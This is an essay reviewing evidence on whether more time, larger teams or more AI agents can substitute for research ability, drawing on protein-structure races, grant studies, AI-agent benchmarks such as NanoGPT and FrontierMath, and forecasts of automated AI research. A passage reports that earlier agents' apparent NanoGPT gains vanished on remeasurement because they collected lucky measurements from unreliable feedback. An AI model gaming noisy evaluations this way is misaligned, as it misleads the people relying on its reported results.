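A tool that doubles the speed of everything researchers do is as good as twice the time only if they never have to wait for anything else. If a project takes six months of a team's own work and six months of experiments, and each step depends on the one before, the tool shortens it from twelve months to nine. In a year the team can then do one and a third projects. That would have taken 16 months without the tool, so doubling the team's speed was worth four extra months rather than twelve. The tool is worth more if the team can usefully work on something else during the experiments.

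A team given more time can use the better chips and other people's results that arrive in the meantime, which a team working faster has to do without. But some tools let researchers do things that no amount of extra time would. A microscope made it possible to discover bacteria in an afternoon, which nobody could have done by looking at pond water for longer with the naked eye.

A tool that speeds up researchers who are working against a deadline can leave them worse off if others use it to bring the deadline closer. Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away, and alignment needs six years of thinking followed by three years of experiments that can't be sped up. Researchers would finish a year early. If a new tool doubled the speed of thinking, they would need only six years in total. But if AI companies also used the tool and built dangerous AI in five years, the researchers would finish a year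 too late.

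## What longer schedules and larger teams do to research results

Faster tools and later deadlines both give researchers more time, but their results improve only if they use that time well. Some of the best evidence on how they use it comes from structural biology, where scientists often race to work out the shape of the same protein. A public archive shows roughly how long they took and how accurate their results were.

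### Races in structural biology

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied 20,434 proteins whose structures scientists had solved for the first time and placed in the Protein Data Bank. To find a structure, a scientist grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it and fits a three-dimensional model to the data. The data bank includes objective measures of quality, such as resolution, which describes how fine a detail the data can reveal.

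Hill and Stein counted a protein as part of a race if a second team had already deposited its own structure when the first team's became public. This definition misses rivals who gave up before depositing anything, but about 8% of the proteins from ordinary university and company laboratories still met it.

Scientists also respond when they only fear that they have rivals. Hill and Stein therefore predicted how many citations each structure would attract, using facts known in advance, such as the species and the number of earlier papers about the protein. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The promising proteins were about 60% more likely to be in a race. Scientists typically took 1.8 years from collecting the X-ray data to depositing the structure, but they took about two and a half months less over the promising proteins. The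 quality of these structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average structure to about the bottom quarter.

The difficulty of promising proteins seems to explain little of the difference in quality, since allowing for their size and complexity removed only about a tenth of it. Structural-genomics groups receive public money to map as many kinds of protein as possible, and they publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. They spent slightly longer on promising proteins than on others. Using these groups as the comparison, Hill and Stein estimate that competition shortened work on promising proteins by more than four months and lowered its quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

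Hill and Stein also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with some preliminary results. Those told that another team was almost certainly doing similar work planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that they probably had no rival. The scientists with a rival scored only 3.4% lower on a list of six precautions, though they were 5% to 10% less inclined to repeat the main experiment or run extra ones. The extra six months may add little, or the list may miss much of what makes research good. Competition also shortened the planned schedule in every other field that Hill and Stein surveyed, but only about 8% of the scientists they contacted gave complete answers.

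Rushing does the most damage when the next team can't build on the result. If an ornithologist publishes a survey of half the species in a region, a colleague can survey the rest. But if a biologist spends six months on a low-resolution structure instead of a year on a high-resolution one, the next team usually has to start again with a new crystal. The high-resolution structure then takes a year and a half of work in total.

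Hill and Stein estimate that such repeats have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at about $120,000 per structure. The lower figure counts only repeats that clearly improved on the original. Even that may be too high, since some teams would probably have solved the structure again anyway, with better equipment or for another purpose.

When someone improved on a structure, it took 3.1 years on average. Racing may therefore produce a first version a few months sooner but delay a good one by years. The delay matters to drug designers, who generally need a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or finer (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). About 35% of the first structures from ordinary laboratories fall short of this.

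### Grants that allow early failure

Funders can give scientists more time directly. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding life science research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appoints scientists for five years, usually renews them at least once, and gives those it does not renew two more years of declining support. It funds the scientist, who can change direction at will. The usual grant from the US National Institutes of Health lasts three to five years and funds a specified project, and a scientist without results at the end may well lose the funding.

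HHMI chooses people who are already doing well, so a simple comparison with other scientists would overstate the effect of its funding. Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious early-career awards but relied on ordinary grants. They gave more weight to award winners whose earlier careers resembled those of the HHMI scientists, then compared how each group's output changed after the date of appointment.

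Judging by the comparison, HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than they otherwise would have, and nearly twice as many that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also published about a third more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. The increase in both great successes and failures suggests that they took on riskier projects.

The study can't show how much of this came from the longer schedule, because HHMI scientists also got freedom to change their plans, tolerance of early failure, prestige, and often more money. Weighting also accounts only for differences that appear in scientists' records, and the institute's judges may have spotted promise that the records didn't show. To isolate the effect of time, a funder could randomly assign equally good applicants to five or ten years of funding, with the same yearly budget and the same rules for changing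 direction.

### Longer budgets for AI agents

That kind of trial is easier to run on AI agents, because an experimenter can give the same model the same task with different amounts of time. In 2024 METR compared agents with human experts on RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

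Each expert attempt lasted eight hours, and the 32-hour figure is the best of several attempts. The experts' lead at 32 hours therefore partly reflects the benefit of several people trying independently. Up to eight hours, the figures do show what one person gained by continuing.

METR (2026) later proposed comparing agents with human researchers by the money they spend, because an agent's experiments can cost far more than its thinking. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement. An agent is better value than human researchers only below that budget.

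METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as they can. Since May 2024, the volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric...*. Two leading contributors told METR that reducing it by a further 1% takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. Most of those hours go into ideas that fail.

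METR started its agents from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds and let each spend about $10,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR measured again, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. People would have gained about 4% for the same money, at $2,500 for each 1%. The best agent had an expenditure horizon of about $3,300, compared with the roughly $250,000 of human effort put into the contest.

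Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its agents ran more experiments than they needed. But it doubts that a less wasteful setup would have changed the horizon much, because the agents had largely stopped improving.

An agent that beats a person with $1,000 doesn't necessarily achieve twice as much when run twice. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. Agents that can find only some kinds of improvement pick those quickly, leaving little within reach for a second run. People are slower but can reach more of the tree. The contest's maintainer told METR that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable but most were small adjustments to settings, which fits METR's explanation that limited ability reduces what agents gain from more time.

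Newer agents may not have this problem, at least on some tasks. *TasteVal* (2026) compares how well AI systems and human experts choose experiments. On four of its tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 consistently did better than the experts at lower cost. An expenditure horizon can't be calculated for those tasks because the experts never matched Claude's results within the budgets tested. There was no clear sign that more GPU time would have put the experts ahead, though their scores varied widely.

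The tasks may partly explain why this result differs from METR's. *TasteVal* measures progress from a naive solution, so there are probably plenty of easy improvements to find. METR's agents began with a program that volunteers had already improved 78 times. Nobody has yet reported how Opus 5.5 would do from METR's starting point.

In *Infrathon*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do with more time. They gave six models 25 problems in making AI systems run more efficiently, with 12 or 24 hours for each problem. In 135 of the 150 runs, the agent improved its best score in the second half of the run. In 51 runs, it set a new best after no progress for at least a quarter of the allotted time. Qwen 3.8 Flash, for example, was stuck at a score of 6.05 on one problem for nearly seven hours and then reached 8.58.

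Longer runs also changed which model looked best. GPT-6 Astra led overall after a quarter of the time, but Opus 5.5 had overtaken it by the halfway point. On one problem, Opus 5.5 spent 24 hours developing a way to compress the working memory of video-generating models. Its method shrank that memory about 20-fold, compared with 7-fold for the best-known human design, and gave better pictures.

These results show that agents can still make progress after many hours, but they don't show that progress stays as fast as it was at the start. A best score can never get worse, and many of the late gains were small. Of the 51 gains that followed a long pause, 22 were 1% or less. Hu and colleagues also didn't have people work on the same problems for 24 hours, so we can't tell whether agents still gain less from extra time than people do.

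Having a large budget also doesn't guarantee using it well. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents each had up to 1,000 GPU-hours to train a language model. Those that used more did not produce models that people rated more highly. Gemini 3.8 Flash used only 19 GPU-hours, and people preferred its model to those of two agents that had used about 1,000 each. But the agents differed in ability, so we can't tell from this result how much better Gemini's model would have been with 1,000 GPU-hours.

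### Adding people

Fred Brooks, who had managed development of a large IBM operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training from colleagues who are already busy, and everyone then has more people to consult. The number of possible pairs rises from 45 in a team of ten to 4,950 in a team of a hundred.

Amdahl's law leaves out the time people spend coordinating, so it implies that extra people always help a little by speeding up whatever work can be shared. The table includes that time for an invented project in which ten days of work must happen in sequence, another 90 can be divided equally, and each person spends a tenth of a day talking to each colleague.

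| People | Sequential work | Shared work | Talking to colleagues | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 19.9 |
| 30 | 10 | 3 | 2.9 | 15.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 20.8 |
| 300 | 10 | 0.3 | 29.9 | 40.2 |

The project goes fastest with 30 people, and 100 people take slightly longer than 10. A manager could do better by splitting the staff into groups so that most people never need to talk to one another. But even if nobody had to talk at all, the project would take at least the ten days of sequential work.

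Large teams also tend to do a different kind of research. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019). They wanted to know whether later work cited a paper in place of the older work it drew on, or alongside it. Their measure of disruption is:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

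Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. If 60 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its references, D is 0.4. A score near 1 means the paper has largely replaced what came before, and a score near −1 means people see it as an extension of earlier work.

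Papers by small teams scored higher on disruption on average, with the typical paper falling by about 70 percentiles as teams grew from one author to 50. Most of the pattern remained when Wu and colleagues followed individual scientists as they moved between large and small teams, so differences in who chooses each kind of team don't fully explain it.

The study is better evidence that large teams do more of the work of developing existing ideas than that their size prevents new ones, so a large team wouldn't necessarily become more original if it lost most of its members. Confirming a known theory with an expensive instrument takes many people, and later papers that cite the result will naturally cite the theory too. Teams that cite more earlier papers also tend to get lower scores, because later authors are more likely to cite at least one of those papers. The findings are consistent with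 Soares's suspicion that hiring more people mostly adds to the kind of work that people can easily share.

AI agents can join a project without months of training, but they may have to wait for the same equipment as human researchers. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a ten-week project in which an agent designed and tested image-recognition models. About 90% of the time went on training runs or queuing for chips. An infinitely fast agent would have saved only about a week if it had run the same experiments in the same order. More agents could have tested more designs at once only if they had more chips.

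### An experiment with growing teams of agents

Trammell would look for his limit on parallel work by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem and the same amount of time. NanoGPT would be a suitable problem because progress is easy to measure.

The table shows possible results of such a trial, with one agent's progress set to 1. The figures assume a parallelization penalty λ of 3/4 and, for simplicity, that ideas don't get harder to find.

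| Agents | No limit | Limit of 100 agents | Better tools raise the limit to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 178 | 32 | 178 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 178 |

If each tenfold increase in agents kept multiplying progress by the same amount, this objection wouldn't apply to the usual forecasts of automated research, at least for groups of that size. If progress levelled off at 100 agents, a forecast that only counted agents would be far too high for a company with 10,000. The experimenters could then repeat the trial with better software for sharing results and dividing up tasks. The limit would cause only a short delay if such improvements raised it easily, but it could hold research back for much longer if they hardly changed it.

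In a real trial, ideas would get harder to find. A hundred agents use up the easy improvements sooner than one agent does, so they achieve less per agent even if they never duplicate one another's work. Trammell says the experiment has to separate this effect from duplication. One way would be to compare ten agents working for a day with one agent working for ten days, since both use the same number of agent-hours and draw on the same supply of ideas. If the lone agent got further, the difference would be the loss from working in parallel.

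Even with perfect coordination, progress could also level off if larger groups had to share a fixed number of chips, because experiments would have to wait. Giving every agent its own chips would avoid this, but at METR's $10,000 per run, a trial with 1,000 agents would cost $10 million.

NanoGPT may also be too favourable a test. Each training run takes about 85 seconds, so an agent could complete about a thousand runs in sequence in a day, using the results of each to plan the next. If a model takes three months to train, the agent could complete only four runs in a year. Even a group that coordinated perfectly on NanoGPT could spend most of a year waiting if it had to test its ideas on models of that size.

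### When more time helped

Slower research was not always better in these studies. Structural-genomics groups deposited structures an average of 0.6 years after collecting the data, compared with 1.7 years for ordinary laboratories, and the genomics groups' structures were better. These groups worked on somewhat smaller proteins, which partly explains the difference. They also rarely wrote papers, while scientists in ordinary laboratories usually wait until they have a draft before depositing a structure. Much of the extra time therefore did not improve quality. It helped when scientists spent it on the crystal, the model or another experiment.

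Hill and Stein expect that rushing lowers quality in fields where good work comes from steady effort. They are less sure about fields that depend on unpredictable breakthroughs. Someone waiting for a lucky idea may work no better in the extra months than in the first ones, though a longer schedule does allow more chances for such an idea to come. The HHMI scientists had such chances because they could keep their funding after an idea failed. They might have chosen safer projects if their reviews had punished every failure, even with the same number of years.

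The software used by Hu and colleagues also prompted agents to keep working whenever they tried to finish early, and private tests scored each new attempt. Without that prompt, some runs would have ended before their late improvements. The tests mattered because an agent with unreliable feedback can spend the extra hours collecting lucky measurements, as GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 did on NanoGPT.

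## Can more time make up for less ability?

On NanoGPT and RE-Bench, AI agents gained less from extra time than people did, which suggests ability affects how much extra time helps. It is less clear whether a weaker researcher will get as far as a stronger one if given enough time.

### How unequal research output is

Scientists differ widely in how much they publish. Kwiek and Roszka (2026) report in *Top performers and top journals* that the most productive 1% of Polish scientists produced about 10% of the country's research over three decades, and the top 10% produced about half. The average scientist in that top tenth therefore published about nine times as much as the average scientist outside it. Kwiek had earlier found that the top tenth produced a similar share in 11 European countries.

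Ability is only one possible reason why some scientists produce more than others. Early success brings money, recognition and easier access to prestigious journals, all of which make later success more likely. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage. If it matters a lot, the ratio between the output of more and less productive scientists should grow as they get older, whereas it should stay the same if some people are four times as productive as others throughout their careers.

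*Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) finds that inequality in publications grows with career age in the exact sciences, engineering, biology and health, but shows no clear pattern in the humanities. Some of that growth could come from less productive scientists giving up research. Kwiek and Roszka also note that cumulative advantage can't explain why some scientists are far ahead at the start of their careers, before they have any success to build on.

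### Mathematics olympiads and later careers

Ability is easier to separate from its rewards when it is measured before careers begin. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, between 1981 and 2000. The average score was 16 out of a possible 42.

Each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematical publications and 4.3% more citations later in life. A ten-point lead therefore corresponded to roughly 30% more publications and 50% more citations. Points on the hardest problems were the best predictor of later success. A gold medallist was 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten best mathematics departments.

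That last figure is based on very few people, since only about 0.2% of the contestants won a Fields Medal. The medal is also only for mathematicians under 40, so someone who took until 55 to prove a theorem as good as a medalist's would count as a failure on this measure.

A score reflects training as well as talent, and Agarwal and Gaule do not try to separate the two. A high score might itself help a career by giving a student confidence or a place at a better university. Agarwal and Gaule say they can't test this directly for scores, but they did compare contestants who narrowly won or missed a medal. An early draft of the study, Gaulé (2018), concluded that the link mostly reflects talent, not early success leading to later success.

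Ability alone was not enough, however. Contestants from low-income countries published 34% less than contestants from rich countries with the same score, and received 56% fewer citations. That is about the gap expected from a 13-point difference in olympiad scores. They were also 16 percentage points less likely to get a doctorate in mathematics, so the gap probably exists partly because some talented people never had the chance to spend years on research, or chose not to.

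*Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2025), a follow-up, also covers olympiads in other sciences. Only about 1,000 students a year win medals, but they go on to win 10% of the most prestigious science prizes, and people without an olympiad medal win the rest. Three in 100 mathematics gold medallists win a major prize, which is a very high rate, but most still don't win one.

These studies show that ability matters a great deal to what people achieve in a career of ordinary length. They can't show that lower scorers would never catch up with more time, because nobody observed them working for longer than that.

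### What happens when a star scientist dies

If exceptional researchers have ideas that others can't replace, their colleagues should do worse without them. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) looked at 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. It compared their co-authors with similar scientists whose eminent co-authors had not died.

The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. Each star had an average of 47 co-authors, so their combined loss equals the entire output of two to four co-authors, on top of the loss of the star's own work. Co-authors who worked on similar topics lost the most. Those whose star had been well connected to funders lost no more than others, which suggests that losing the star's ideas hurt their output more than losing the star's influence.

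Whole fields recovered better from the death of a star scientist than the star's collaborators did. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied the research areas of 452 stars who had died. The number of papers by the stars' collaborators fell by about 21%, but the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%, which fully made up for the loss after five years. The newcomers worked on the field's main topics but drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the star.

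So these fields did not depend on one person's ability. But the newcomers may have been as able as the people they replaced, so their success does not show that less able researchers could have done the same work with more time. The study also covers only the life sciences, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying it to fields such as pure mathematics, where people work in very small teams.

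### The burden of knowledge

Researchers have to learn what others have discovered before they can add to it, and there is more to learn every year. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008), the economist Benjamin Jones looked for the effects of this in American patents from 1975 to 1999.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Average number of inventors on a patent | Rose from 1.73 to 2.33 |
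| Age at first invention | Rose by 0.66 years per decade |
| Chance that an inventor working alone switches field between patents | Fell by about 6% per decade |

Inventors seem to be training for longer, specialising more and relying more on one another. The age figures are the least certain, because Jones could find birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and that quarter was not a random sample.

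Jones also compared fields and found that patents building on a larger number of earlier patents had larger teams and more specialised inventors, but that these inventors were hardly any older. In 31 of 36 fields, people made their first invention at about 29. Jones attributes this to people choosing their field as well as their training. If one field required ten more years of study for the same reward, few would enter it, so people in fields with more to learn specialise more narrowly instead.

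The burden of knowledge is mainly a limit on the time in one person's life, not on calendar time. Suppose inventors work from 29 to 60. If the starting age kept rising at the same rate for a century, they would start at nearly 36 and lose about a fifth of their productive years. *Age and Great Invention* (2005), also by Jones, points out that the loss is worse if people are most able when they are young. Longer careers, faster learning or better textbooks would help, but another century to solve a problem would not, since each new generation starts by knowing nothing and has more to learn than the one before.

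Narrow knowledge can also limit what researchers are able to do, and more time may not help. When Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor designed the first microprocessor, they didn't know how to turn the design into a working chip, but they knew what was missing and could hand the work over to Federico Faggin, who did. But if a discovery depends on a connection between two fields, a team of specialists may never find it if none of them knows enough about both fields to notice it. AI systems should have less trouble with this, because a single model can learn about many fields.

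### Older AI models with more attempts

An experimenter can keep an AI model's ability fixed and vary its working time. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, from October 2025, reports on 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a set of about 350 very hard mathematics problems. The share of problems solved at least once rose with more runs at first, but appeared to level off below 50%.

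Some earlier results had suggested that each doubling of attempts adds about the same number of solved problems, in which case GPT-5 would eventually have solved them all. Adding every other model that Epoch AI had tested raised the total only to 57%. But those other models had solved at least 7% of the problems that GPT-5 missed in all 32 runs, so trying a different model can help when repeating the same one doesn't.

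A problem that GPT-5 fails to solve in 32 attempts may be impossible or just very hard. If GPT-5 had a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would still fail all 32 times in 72% of cases.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of the test, in each of two runs. It solved four of the same problems both times, for a total of eight different problems. Ecologists use a similar overlap to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking and releasing the fish they catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. Applied here, this method suggests that the model can solve only about nine of the problems. The true number could be higher, because the method misses problems that the model would solve only very rarely.

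Newer models did far better. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored about 88% on Tier 4, and both it and GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 87% on the easier tiers, according to Digital Applied (2026). These scores are not directly comparable with the older ones, because Epoch AI had meanwhile corrected 135 problems and removed 12. All models scored higher on the corrected test, which suggests that some right answers had been marked wrong before.

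If some of the problems GPT-5 never solved had wrong answer keys, part of its apparent ceiling was a fault in the test, because more attempts don't help when the correct answer is marked wrong. In the worst case, about 42% of the test's problems were faulty, and these could account for most of the ones GPT-5 never solved. Running the model 32 times on the corrected test would show how much of the ceiling is real.

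### Why the number of attempts rises so fast

A weaker model may need an enormous number of attempts, even if it could in principle solve any problem. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models of different sizes from one family on arithmetic and algorithmic problems. Each model's chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially as the problems got longer. It fell more slowly for larger models, but doubling a model's size less than doubled the length of problem it could solve.

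The larger models were right more often, but they did not reach their correct answers in fewer steps. A large model was therefore not equivalent to a small one with more time.

Tadepalli cites a similar model by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which an AI agent is equally likely to fail in each hour of a task, with hours measured by how long the task takes a person. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. The table compares an older AI with a time horizon of one hour and a newer one with a horizon of eight hours. METR found that the horizon of the best AI models has doubled every 131 days since 2023, so the newer AI would have come out about 13 months later.

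| Length of task for a person | Older model's chance per attempt | Newer model's chance per attempt | Attempts the older model needs to match one by the newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 92% | 4 |
| 4 hours | 6% | 71% | 19 |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 50% | 177 |
| 16 hours | 1 in 65,536 | 25% | About 19,000 |
| 40 hours | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 3% | About 35 billion |

The older model has some chance of success in every row, so it has no strict ceiling. Extra attempts make up for its weakness on a four-hour task, especially if it is much cheaper to run, but they are useless in practice on a 40-hour task.

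These figures assume that each attempt starts afresh and that one mistake ruins it. Real agents can notice and fix mistakes, so one long attempt may work better than many short ones. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) tries to predict which is better by separately measuring how long a model takes to find a strategy and how long it then takes to carry it out. The test uses 35 hard olympiad problems and a fixed budget of eight blocks of 200,000 tokens, which the model can use for one long attempt or divide among up to eight shorter ones.

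Suppose a proof takes three blocks to write once the model has the right idea. Eight attempts of one block each will all fail, while a single attempt of eight blocks can succeed if the model finds the idea within the first five. But if the proof is short and the model tends to stick with its first idea, eight separate attempts are better.

### What a reliable checker adds

Epoch AI used an answer key to count a problem as solved if any of the 32 attempts was right. Researchers working on an open problem have no answer key, so they also need a way to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) therefore argues for measuring what a model's attempts contain separately from how well the whole system performs when it has to choose an answer.

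Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem. Five give the right answer, 30 give the same wrong answer, and the others are all different. If a computer can check the answers, it will find the right one. When nobody can check them, a widely used method is to take the most common answer, which here is wrong. More attempts will only make it more certain that the wrong answer is the most common.

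Even when a checker is very good, most of the solutions it accepts can be wrong if correct ones are rare enough. Suppose it accepts every correct solution but also one in 1,000 wrong ones. On the 16-hour task in the table, 99.7% of the newer model's accepted solutions would be correct, compared with only 1.5% of the older model's. Running the older model for longer would produce more accepted solutions, but the share that are correct would be just as small.

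Extra time is most useful to a weaker researcher in fields such as formal mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof. It is less useful where only another researcher or AI system can judge the work, because that reviewer might make the same mistake.

### Research taste in forecasts

Some forecasts of AI progress treat ability and time as interchangeable. The AI Futures Project's model multiplies what a laboratory learns from its experiments by a factor for research taste. One of its inputs is the ratio of the best researchers' taste to the median researcher's, which determines how much AI research benefits as AI systems improve from average to outstanding.

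The sixfold difference in the survey Davidson cites is a guess about overall ability, not only taste, but it can illustrate the method. If the ratio is six, the best researchers learn as much from one experiment as median researchers do from six, so a median team with the same chips could match a year of the best team's work in about six years.

The ratio between the best researchers' taste and the median researcher's matters even more once AI systems become better than any person. Suppose an AI is as far above the best researchers as they are above the median, and each such step multiplies taste by the same amount. The AI would learn 36 times as much from each experiment as a median researcher if the ratio is six, but only nine times as much if it is three. A disagreement about how much today's researchers differ can therefore become a much larger disagreement about superhuman AI, and there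 are no observations of superhuman AI to check it against.

A single multiplier, like the formulas that treat labour as an amount, implies that enough ordinary experiments can always match an inspired one.

### Cheaper AI labour and new abilities

Tadepalli's model, which separates efficiency (more AI labour from the same chips) from capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do), puts a limit on how far extra time can replace ability. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and people have to do the rest, research can go at most this many times as fast as it would with people alone, however much AI labour there is:

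maximum speed-up = [1 / (1 − α)]^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

| Share of tasks AI can do (α) | Maximum speed-up if σ = 0 | Maximum speed-up if σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's central value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 130,000 |

Giving the same AI more time is like adding AI labour, so it can bring research closer to this maximum, but only new abilities can raise it. New abilities aren't enough on their own either, because they spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more tasks.

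For AI progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people, each doubling of cumulative research must more than double both the supply of AI labour and the maximum. The returns to research must therefore be above 1 for both. For AI labour, the returns equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff, or 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

The figure for capability is 3.45. Tadepalli derives it from the growth in AI's time horizon, crediting 46% of that growth to better software. Each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that previously only people could do.

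| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns for efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Returns for capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Tadepalli warns that the data are too weak to treat 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The comparison between the rows is more reliable. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations, which suggests that companies are more likely to run short of AI labour than of tasks that AI can do.

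This result seems to favour the view that ability is not the main limit, but it depends on how Tadepalli defines the terms. Tadepalli counts doing the same task better as efficiency, so one AI that chooses experiments brilliantly is equivalent to many AIs that choose them adequately. The model therefore assumes that quantity can replace quality within each task, which is much of what people disagree about. Its task lengths also come from software and research tasks that human professionals had completed, so they can't measure how hard it is to make a discovery that everyone has so far failed to make.

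The estimate for efficiency is also very uncertain. One of its sources implies that the compute AI needs for the same performance falls by a factor of about 3.2 each year, while another implies a factor of 1.1. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing everything else in the model would.

### Experiments on time and ability

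AI companies could test old models much more thoroughly than Epoch AI did. They could run a model from 2025 thousands of times on problems with reliable answers, and publish how often it solved each one. If the model solved many of the problems it had missed in 32 attempts when given 1,000, and more when given 10,000, those problems were within its ability, but its chance of solving them on any one attempt was low. If it still failed the same problems after every increase, a limit on its ability would become more plausible, though never certain.

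*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* includes olympiad problems with hints that describe a working strategy in at most 25 words. Giving these hints to an old model would help to show what it lacks. If the model solves a problem with the hint but fails in thousands of attempts without it, it can carry out the solution but can't find the idea. If it fails even with the hint, it needs more than the idea to solve the problem.

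Varying ability and time separately is harder in people, but possible. A funder could offer research fellowships at random to olympiad contestants from poor countries who had similar scores, which would show how much the chance to do research adds at a given level of ability. To test the forecasters' ratio, a company could give some median researchers six times as many experiments as its best ones, along with the time to run them, and then test both groups' ideas in a full-sized model. If the best researchers' ideas still worked better, either six would be too low or extra experiments couldn't replace their advantage.

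## What the solution of famous problems says about a ceiling

None of these trials would last long enough to show what a century of work can do. But able mathematicians worked on some problems for a century or more before anyone solved them, and in 2026 AI systems helped to solve several of the most famous. A solution shows that the problem was within reach of whoever found it. It is harder to tell whether earlier researchers lacked time, people, a tool, an idea or ability.

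### Seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that the equation a^n + b^n = c^n has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians had failed to prove this for over 300 years when Andrew Wiles came across the problem in 1963, aged ten. After becoming a mathematician, he put it aside to study elliptic curves, which come from a certain kind of cubic equation and seemed unrelated to Fermat's claim.

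Other people found the connection. In the 1950s Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura began to suspect that every elliptic curve corresponds to a modular form, a highly symmetric kind of function. In the mid-1980s Gerhard Frey argued that any exception to Fermat's claim would produce an elliptic curve with no matching modular form. Jean-Pierre Serre worked out what was missing from the argument, and Ken Ribet proved it in 1986. From then on, a proof that enough elliptic curves have matching modular forms would also prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

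Wiles began looking for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the summer of 1986 and told almost nobody for seven years. He announced a proof in June 1993, but within months a colleague checking the manuscript found a gap. Wiles repaired it in September 1994 with help from his former student Richard Taylor. The repair combined the method that had failed with one he had abandoned years earlier.

Wiles needed those years, but they would have been of little use to him in 1950, when nobody had a reason to connect Fermat's Last Theorem with elliptic curves. He also relied on a technique that Barry Mazur developed in the 1980s. A mathematician of equal ability who started in 1950 would have had to make several other people's discoveries first, and most of those people weren't trying to prove the theorem. Ability presumably mattered too, since Ribet understood the problem in 1986 as well as anyone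 and thought the remaining step was out of reach.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the distribution of prime numbers to the points where a certain function equals zero. He guessed that all these zeros, apart from some easily understood ones, lie on a single line. If he was right, the primes are spread about as evenly as they would be if chance had scattered them. Mathematicians knew that each of these zeros is less than 1/2 away from the line, but for more than a century they couldn't replace 1/2 with any smaller number.

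AI approached the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis in stages. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had found a different new result while trying. By October AI had proved that no nontrivial zero of the zeta function is more than 3/8 away from the critical line. Scott Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says this already had most of the consequences for number theory that a full proof would have. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked through the argument.

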